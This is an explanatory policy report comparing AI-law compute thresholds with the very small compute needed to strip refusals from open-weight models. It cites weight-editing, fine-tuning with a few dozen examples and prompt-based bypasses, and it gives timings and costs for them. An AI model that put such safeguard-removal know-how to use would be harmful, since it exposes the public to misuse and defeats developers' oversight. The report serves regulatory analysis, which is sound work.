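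*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by WXXI News, gives an even lower figure. In it, Noam Schwartz says anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can remove a model's refusals. Schwartz heads Alice, which sells AI security testing and also worked with the Financial Times on its tests. He doesn't name a model. His claim is plausible for a model with a few billion parameters but very unlikely to hold for one with a trillion, whose weights would not fit on such a laptop.

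A person who lacks the hardware to load a large model can also look for a prompt that gets past its refusals, without changing the weights. Mindgard, another security company, did this with Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 in a week, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That is far longer than ten minutes, but it didn't use any training compute either.

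### How many altered models are in circulation?

NPR found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, whose safeguards had been removed by editing the model without training, up from about 600 in 2024. They now outnumber the models there that lost their safeguards in other ways, according to a University of Nebraska at Omaha research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. CBS News later counted more than 8,000 by searching the site for the technique's usual name. Such a search counts anything people have labelled with that name, including copies, and misses models with other labels.

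Wider counts cover every method of removal. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identifies 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, and the number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which appeared two months later, draws on 8,608 repositories, the site's term for a published folder of files. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the largest total, 12,360. The three counts used different searches and definitions, so the small increase from 11,598 to 12,360 does not show that growth has slowed. The tenfold rise NPR reported is better evidence of a trend, although part of it may reflect people adopting a popular label.

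The 2026 count is the most useful for judging how much compute removal takes, because it separates originals from copies. A language model sorted 17,727 candidates and classed 3,471 as original altered models. The other 8,889 repositories were mostly compressed copies, blends of existing models, and harmful training data. So at most about 28% of the 12,360 repositories represent a removal that somebody had to carry out. The developer claims more than 3,500 models from his program alone, which is more than the researchers counted from all methods together. He may be counting copies, or the researchers' search may have missed some models.

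Download counts give a rough idea of how many people start from a model that someone else has altered. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per altered model, or about 179 million in total, but one person can download a model many times, and a few popular models can account for much of the average. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the altered models as breaking its content policy.

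Some users never handle a model file. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* also counts 1,643 GitHub projects that build in an altered model, recommend one or use one by default.

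## At how much training compute do AI laws take effect, and why there?

Legislators set the compute thresholds in AI law mainly with newly trained models in mind. The European Union has the lowest threshold for general-purpose models, 10²³ FLOP. Most other laws start at 10²⁶, a thousand times higher. During 2026 a dispute grew over a threshold between these, 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU already uses it, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants it in American law.

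### Two figures in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Act gives no compute figure for this category, but European Commission guidelines from July 2025 count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only indicative, and Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* lists weather forecasting and transcription as specialised uses that stay outside the category even above it.

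The Commission chose 10²³ operations because that is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and the Act's preamble uses a billion parameters as its example of a general model. At six operations per parameter per token, this is enough to train such a model on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3. Developers of models above the threshold must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the documentation requirement.

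The EU AI Act itself sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

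Neither European threshold includes a financial test, and the exemption for open-weight models does not cover those with systemic risk. Digital Magazin cites an estimate by RTR, an Austrian regulator, that Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That estimate puts it well into the systemic-risk category. The FAR.AI team removed this model's refusals with 51 examples.

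### 10²⁶ in the United States and South Korea

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more compute than that, including how they protected its weights and how it did in adversarial tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. At the time, nobody had publicly announced a language model above 10²⁶.

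The order defined a dangerous model by what it could do, even if the developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses. Under that approach, a model with dangerous capabilities belongs under oversight from the start, and removing its refusals does not change its category.

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to Biden's order. It also mistakenly defines FLOPs as operations "per second", which would make the threshold a speed rather than a total. Digital Magazin reports finding the same mistake in official documents. The order did contain a threshold in operations per second, but it applied to computing clusters.

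California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report on it at release and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opposition by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping models below the compute threshold.

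New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that passed the legislature in 2025 combined the 10²⁶ figure with a test of the developer's compute spending, but later amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Illinois's SB 315 very likely uses the same compute threshold as the California and New York laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill groups the three as closely related. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes recent state frontier laws as sharing both the 10²⁶ threshold and the definition of a large developer.

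South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the threshold for its safety duties to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. The duties apply only if the system also meets the decree's conditions on how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights. The operator of a covered system must manage risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the science ministry.

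| Law | Status in December 2026 | Training compute | Money test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | 10²³, indicative | None | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | 10²⁵, presumption | None | Notification, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for biological data | None | Reports to the government on training, security and tests |
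| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Release and incident reports; risk framework for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue | Risk framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Probably 10²⁶ | Probably as in California | Closely related to California's and New York's |
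| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force | 10²⁶, with further conditions | None | Risk management, incident monitoring, reports to the ministry |

All these laws therefore apply according to the total compute that went into a model. Separate thresholds determine how they treat someone who adds a little compute to another developer's model.

### Why count compute at all?

A regulator cannot examine every model, so it needs an easy way to decide which ones to examine. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (unrelated to the Commission study of the same name) that compute is the best measure available for this. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers have to reserve processors before training, so they know roughly how much compute they will use, and the duties can begin before the model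 exists. Outsiders can also check the amount to some extent from the hardware and time a developer rented.

A high compute threshold also exempts small developers, who can't afford such large training runs. This is part of its appeal to legislators who don't want to burden start-ups. At the earlier assumptions of one H100 at 30% utilisation and $3 an hour, 10²³ FLOP costs about $280,000, 10²⁵ about $28 million and 10²⁶ about $280 million. These amounts cover only the final training run, and they fall as processors improve. A university group could conceivably pay for 10²³ FLOP, but very few organisations could pay for 10²⁶.

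Heim and Koessler want to use compute as a first filter, without claiming that it measures risk. Crossing a threshold would trigger notification and closer study, and the developer's further duties would depend on the results. The AI Act mostly follows this pattern, since a developer can contest the presumption, but the testing duties apply as long as the presumption stands.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support a fixed threshold. Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperforms Falcon 180B, released in 2023, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. By the six-operations formula, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10²⁴. Developers had learned to select data better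 and to train small models for longer. They can also improve a finished model by letting it use tools or reason longer before answering, which adds little or no training compute.

Heim and Koessler have a fair answer to the Falcon example. The two models are a year apart, and a regulator sorting this year's models does not need a measure that ranks them correctly against last year's. Companies at the frontier adopt better methods and also use more compute, so the most capable models at any one time are still mostly those trained with the most compute. Errors also do less damage when a compute threshold is used to filter models than when it is used to ban or permit them.

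That answer works only while someone keeps the number up to date, and it does nothing about dangers that start at a fixed level of ability. A model that knows enough biology to help with a weapon is dangerous even if ten larger models know more. Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Researchers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but it is much harder to forecast whether it will be able to plan a cyberattack. She recommends setting thresholds relative to current models and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

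Heim and Koessler also accept updates and additional measures, so the disagreement is about what to do in the meantime. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists several alternatives to compute, including test results, revenue, number of users and how people use a model, but nobody can fully observe any of these before a model has been trained. Compute still looks better than the alternatives for finding the next large model early, but for the reasons Hooker gives, it can't assure us that every model below the threshold is safe.

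In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, partly because he thought rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold but lighter duties.

A newer proposal would measure ability during training. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). Perplexity limits would account for better methods, which a FLOP count misses, but they would still leave Hooker's problem of inferring a particular dangerous ability from a prediction score.

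All of these arguments rest on the correlation between compute and model ability. They give no reason to think that compute also correlates with a model's willingness to comply. When the FAR.AI team removed refusals, compliance rose steeply but the models' scores on dangerous knowledge hardly changed.

### Should the line move up or down?

The EU chose 10²⁵ FLOPs at the end of 2023, when the Commission thought it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By the end of 2026, training the leading models took about 10²⁷ FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The EU threshold now covers a large part of the industry. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update by then,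 but the Commission had not committed to one.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. One meant to cover the most advanced models has to rise as developers train bigger ones, while one meant to cover any model able to do a given amount of harm has to fall, because better methods reach the same ability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023 would take only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in late 2026. The AI Act leans towards covering the most advanced models, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them and empowers the Commission to amend the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

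The main bill in the US Congress, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, keeps the higher threshold and would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require all developers of these models, whatever their revenue or spending, to produce a report at release and to report critical incidents. A developer must also publish a risk framework and pay for an annual audit if, over 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain a licensed outside organisation for continuing assessment. According to Trahan's office, the civil penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

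A new official at the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. This fits badly with the criteria in the same clause, which include advances in algorithmic efficiency, the main reason to think that a dangerous model might one day need less than 10²⁶. If that happened, Congress would have to lower the threshold.

Other legislators have been just as unwilling to let officials change the threshold. California's legislators dropped the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers and replaced it with annual recommendations from a state department. A Senate bill from autumn 2025 also used 10²⁶ and let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would need a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. These limits protect developers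 from sudden changes in the rules, but they make frequent updates much less likely, and Hooker calls for such updates, as do Heim and Koessler.

Anthropic (2026) proposed the lower figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, in a June 2026 policy framework. It recommended covering developers who train models with more compute than that and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research and development. It acknowledged that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense. It also wanted an agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

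News broke in October that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the bill represented the June proposals. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected in a post on 17 October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post. He objected again on 30 November, arguing, according to EconoTimes, that 10²⁵ is about 100 times below the leading models and that compliance costs would fall hardest on smaller firms, which are less able to absorb them than established laboratories.

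Sacks is right about the distance, and a well-funded start-up could also afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, at perhaps $28 million. But under the June framework, passing the compute figure is not enough for a company to be covered. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending could train a model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for about $140 million, and have no obligations. His objection therefore holds only if the draft bill leaves out the revenue and spending tests, or if many companies grow past them, which his "eventually" may be meant to cover. The draft is private, so outsiders cannot easily check. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the tests to the framework but does not confirm that they are in the bill.

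Anthropic's proposal sets a lower compute figure than the FRONTIER Act but is not stricter overall. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. The two would also cover different companies. A firm that earns $600 million from AI and trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall under Anthropic's framework but not the FRONTIER Act. A start-up with little revenue that spent $400 million a year on research and trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to meet the FRONTIER Act's basic duties but would have none under Anthropic's framework.

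Congress had passed neither by the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Act's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, began reworking it after Democrats won both chambers in November, and may proceed without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. None of the changes the roundup lists concerns the compute threshold.

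## When does changing another developer's model bring legal duties?

In the European Union, someone who changes another developer's general-purpose model takes on legal duties if the change is significant. The main sign of a significant change is how much compute it used, measured as a share of the compute used for the original training. California's legislature passed a bill with a fixed compute threshold for modified models in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, and its successor has no separate threshold for them.

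### One third of the original

Under the AI Act, duties fall on a model's provider, which is roughly whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market under their own name. The Act's preamble mentions that people may fine-tune models into new ones, but does not explain when doing so makes them providers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a person or company that modifies another developer's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

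If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the threshold for the model's category: a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. The table applies both versions of the rule to three open-weight models, using the earlier compute estimates and cost assumptions (an H100 at 30% utilisation and $3 an hour).

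| Original model | Its training compute | One third of that | Cost | Fallback | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10²³ | $650,000 | 3.3 × 10²² | $93,000 |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $3.5 million | 3.3 × 10²² | $93,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $35 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $9.3 million |

The fallback is lower in every row, by a factor of 38 for Falcon, so a modifier gains nothing by not knowing the original figure. The parameter count and the number of training tokens are enough for an estimate, and the European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%.

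Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so using a third of the original compute means training on about a third as much text. For Llama 3 8B, that is nearly five trillion tokens. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same data takes more compute on a larger model, so people modifying small models could have stayed under a fixed threshold more easily. It gives no comparable reason for choosing a third over, say, a tenth. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test and calls the test primarily forward-looking.

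Which operations count depends on the original model's category. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. For a model with systemic risk, it also counts compute used to generate private training examples with another model, including examples the modifier discards. Testing the finished model doesn't count. Editing the weights without training still requires running the model to calculate the edit, and one could fairly argue that those runs contribute directly to the change. The compute counted for such an edit may therefore be more than zero, though it is very small.

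Only changes by another party can create a new provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that a model remains the same model if its original developer keeps training it after release. It is less clear who counts as making the change when a customer fine-tunes a model hosted by its developer. The Commission regards control of the weights as an important factor. OpenAI held the weights throughout when Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4, so on that basis OpenAI might count as the one who modified it.

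The rule seems to have stayed the same through 2026. In April 2026 the European Commission's Q&A page still gave the one-third test. The 10²³ figure in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's update, also matches the 2025 text. The update gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July, which might suggest a revision, but the second is exactly a year after the date of the original guidelines.

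### What a modifier would owe

A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has duties only for the modification. They must document what they changed, adopt a copyright policy for the data they added and publish a summary of that data. If they are outside the EU, they must also appoint a representative there. If they release the model under a free and open-source licence, they need only the copyright policy and the summary.

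None of these duties would require anyone to restore a model's refusals or test what the model does without them. The summary of training data would probably be the most useful, since a regulator might learn from it that the data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers.

The duties are heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the European Commission then presumes that the modified model does too. The new provider must meet all the systemic-risk duties, even if it releases the model under an open licence, and must include an estimate of the compute when it notifies the Commission. Because those duties include reducing systemic risk, the provider would find it very hard to justify removing the model's refusals.

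The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with almost no turnover could still in principle be fined up to €15 million.

The rule also applies only to modifiers who place the model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. It therefore does not cover someone who alters a model and keeps it on a home computer, however much compute they use. Uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, but it is much less clear whether a hobbyist's free upload is a commercial activity.

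Companies can't always avoid the rule by keeping a model in-house. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that developers never release publicly. The Commission's examples include internal use that is essential to a service for others. The company that reportedly sells access to GLM-5.3 without safeguards would probably meet this condition if it had European customers. But it would have duties as a provider only if its change to the model was also significant.

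### Could "systemic risk" cover a cheap removal?

The compute test is only an indicator of whether a change significantly affects a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change that makes one of the most capable models help with a chemical weapon certainly looks significant for systemic risk, regardless of how much compute it used.

The wording gives this argument some support. The European Commission lists systemic risk beside capabilities, which would be redundant if risk could change only when capabilities did. The Commission also expects a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute to change the model significantly, but this doesn't imply that smaller modifications won't. It adds that every case will need its own assessment.

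Even modifications that use little compute can change a model's capabilities a great deal. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research by Davidson and others on ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a search engine. Most of the methods improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Where they involved fine-tuning, it typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, under a thirtieth of what the EU test requires.

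The Act's definition of systemic risk is a bigger obstacle. It covers a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and removing refusals leaves a model's capabilities roughly unchanged. The Commission also holds that safeguards don't take a model out of the systemic-risk category. In its view, even a model with excellent refusals still poses systemic risk, which the developer has to keep managing. That makes it harder to argue that removing refusals creates a new risk.

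The European Commission shifts duties to someone who makes a large modification to a systemic-risk model because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how the modification will change the risk. But any developer who publishes weights in 2026 can foresee that somebody will remove the refusals, so by the Commission's own reasoning, that risk belongs in the original developer's assessment. There is still a fairly convincing argument that removing refusals could change the modifier's status. That status depends on how much the risk has changed, and refusals must reduce risk to some extent, or there would be little point in counting safeguards as a way to manage it.

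The argument would in any case apply only to the largest open-weight models, because removing the refusals of a small model such as Llama 3 8B does not give it the high-impact capabilities required for systemic risk.

Commentators differ in how firmly they state the rule. The Technology's Legal Edge article *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that whether a modification is significant depends on the individual case, with a general presumption that it is significant above one third. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* also describes an assumption that applies above that threshold. Neither account implies that a modifier below the threshold is free of legal duties.

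The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, however, reports that the rules cover modifiers only if they use more than a third of the original compute. The European Commission's question-and-answer page likewise says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed that share. This is a stricter condition than the one in the guidelines, which treat the figure only as a sign that a modification is significant.

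Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission has said that it will base enforcement on the guidelines, and its public explanation of them leaves out modifications that use little compute. For now, a developer who removes a model's refusals with little compute would very probably have no duties as a provider, although the Commission has kept the option of deciding otherwise for the most capable models.

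### Comparing how the two models behave

Regulators could also compare the original and altered models directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) developed several ways to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study is part of a collection that informed the guidelines, according to the European Commission's *New JRC collection* (2025). The study does not represent the Commission's position, and it leaves any numerical threshold to policymakers.

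The method they favour scores each model on four broad cognitive abilities and adds up the differences, ignoring whether each score rose or fell:

distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here a₁ to a₄ are the original model's scores and b₁ to b₄ are the altered model's. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the altered model counts as new. A refusal removal that lowered one score by 0.1 and left the others unchanged would give a distance of 0.1, while fine-tuning that raised all four by 0.5 would give a distance of 2. A good refusal removal would give a distance close to zero, because it is meant to keep the model's abilities intact.

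Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. The calculation uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, and corrects for the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models with the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A similarity of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If observed agreement is 0.9 and expected agreement is 0.6, the similarity is 0.75. This method detects narrower changes, and a regulator could choose questions from a field of particular concern. It would still probably miss refusal removal. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed models' refusals, the multiple-choice scores, which also relied on the models' probabilities, hardly changed.

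Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and that this can change its risk. They suggest adding propensities to the list of scores but leave the details for future work. If the list included compliance, removing a model's refusals would register as a very large change.

Testing behaviour takes more work than counting compute, so they also discuss proxies, such as the amount of compute or data used in a modification. They recommend experiments to test how well each proxy predicts a change in behaviour. The one-third rule is one such proxy, and the Commission's guidelines cite no experiments of this kind to support it.

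The AI Act already has a test for modifications to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and it doesn't use a compute threshold. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects either the system's intended purpose or its compliance with the Act. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this test doesn't apply directly to general-purpose models, because they have no intended purpose.

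### California's two approaches

Under SB 1047, which was vetoed, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A covered model was generally one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning Llama 3 405B would not have brought these duties, because that model was not covered.

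If the original model was trained with 10²⁶ operations, the Californian threshold is 30% of that total, close to the EU's one third. The gap grows for larger models because the Californian threshold is fixed at 3 × 10²⁵ operations. For an original trained with 10²⁷ operations, the EU threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁶, about eleven times the Californian one.

The dollar test would have mattered little at first, because at $3 an hour for an H100, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $83 million, more than eight times the $10 million minimum. The test would have begun to exempt people only after computing became much cheaper, when a small company might have been able to afford that much compute.

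SB 1047 would have kept responsibility with the original developer when fine-tuning fell below the bill's threshold. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the model's derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Removing refusals takes little compute, so it would have been mainly a problem for the company that published the weights. This is one reason the bill worried people who release open-weight models.

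Its successor, SB 53, has no fine-tuning threshold. It adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run, and classes the model as a frontier model if the total exceeds 10²⁶ operations. If an open-weight model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and somebody removes its refusals with another 10¹⁸, the altered model is still a frontier model because the original training run alone exceeded the threshold.

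Altering the model does not make the person in the example a frontier developer. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute of their own to meet the threshold. This person used 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of the required amount. One could argue that they also "used" the compute that went into the weights they downloaded, since the law counts it towards the model's total, but that strains the ordinary meaning of the word.

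Cumulative counting therefore mainly affects companies that keep training their own models. It also seems to leave a gap. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the result is a frontier model, but on the natural reading neither company is a frontier developer, because neither has used 10²⁶ operations itself.

The European Commission's guidelines avoid this confusion. They also add the compute used to produce any pre-existing weights to a model's total, but they use a separate significance test to decide whether the person who modified the model is a provider.

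### An export rule that exempted published weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The rule exempted published weights. In May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

The exemption depended on whether the weights were public, so it would also have covered an altered model posted for anyone to download. The harder case was a company that trained a published model further and kept the result private. Even if the original training counted toward the threshold, a company that started from Llama 3 405B, one of the largest open-weight models at the time, would have had to add 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations to reach it. The rule was meant to keep powerful models out of certain countries, and it did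 not depend on whether a model refused harmful requests.

### Should the duty fall on the modifier?

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with risky modifications. Governments could regulate the people who modify models, require the original developers to reduce the risk, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. They define downstream developers broadly, to include people who connect a model to other software without changing its weights as well as those who fine-tune it.

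Their main worry about regulating modifiers directly is how many there are. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when they wrote, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Most modifiers were doing something harmless, and compliance costs would fall hardest on the smallest of them. Modifiers may also know too little about how a model works to judge how they have changed its risks.

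Regulating the original developers, rather than those who modify their models, covers fewer and richer companies, but these companies can't predict every modification. Strict duties might also lead them to restrict useful modifications. If a developer's precautions failed, a regulator with no power over modifiers might be unable to step in.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and a duty on original developers to reduce the risks from modification. They would impose duties directly on modifiers only where someone could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These duties might include testing an altered model for dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents.

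This division of duties works best when the original developer keeps the weights and so has some control over modifications. Direct duties on modifiers therefore matter most for open-weight models. Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier who holds the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks than one who works through a hosted service.

The case for direct duties applies well to removing refusals from a very capable open-weight model, but the proposed duties suit a company that has raised the risk by accident. Such a company may well test its model and repair the damage it finds, whereas someone who removed the refusals on purpose already knows what the test would find.

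## How far below the thresholds do the measured removals fall?

Removing the refusals of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the largest job that Volkov timed, took at most 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The lowest threshold for modified models, the EU's fallback of a third of 10²³ FLOP, is about 40,000 times higher. Some companies use enough compute to reach a modification threshold when they change open-weight models, but they do it to make the models more capable.

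### From minutes to operations

Volkov's times convert to FLOP by the hardware method. NVIDIA's data sheet gives the A100 a peak of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for this work. The 70-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, on one A100:

2,700 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ = 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

This figure is a ceiling because it assumes full utilisation. At 30% utilisation, the job would have taken 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter model took five minutes, which gives a ceiling of 9.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation.

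Counting operations from the size of the model gives a rough check on the training times. LoRA takes about four operations per parameter per token, so at 30% utilisation the larger job would have processed about 900,000 tokens and the smaller one about 880,000. These counts are close, as expected if both models trained on the same text. The smaller of Volkov's two sets has 5,000 examples, so 900,000 tokens would be 180 per example in a single pass, a plausible length for a question and a short answer.

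The table shows how many times each removal's compute would have to be multiplied to reach each of four thresholds. The third row is an estimate for the largest Llama 3 model, based on the 51 examples used by Dombrowski and colleagues, 500 tokens per example and a generous 100 passes. The fourth row allows 100 A100-hours for any model, which is most of what Gade and colleagues could have bought with their budget in 2023.

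| Removal | FLOP | To a third of 10²³ | To a third of 10²⁵ | To 10²⁵ | To 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 5 minutes on one A100 | at most 9.4 × 10¹⁶ | 360,000 | 36 million | 110 million | 1.1 billion |
| Llama 3 70B, 45 minutes on one A100 | at most 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 40,000 | 4 million | 12 million | 120 million |
| Llama 3 405B, 100 passes over 51 examples | about 6.2 × 10¹⁸ | 5,400 | 540,000 | 1.6 million | 16 million |
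| Any model, 100 A100-hours | at most 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 300 | 30,000 | 89,000 | 890,000 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trial edit, 21 B200-hours | at most 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 190 | 19,000 | 58,000 | 580,000 |

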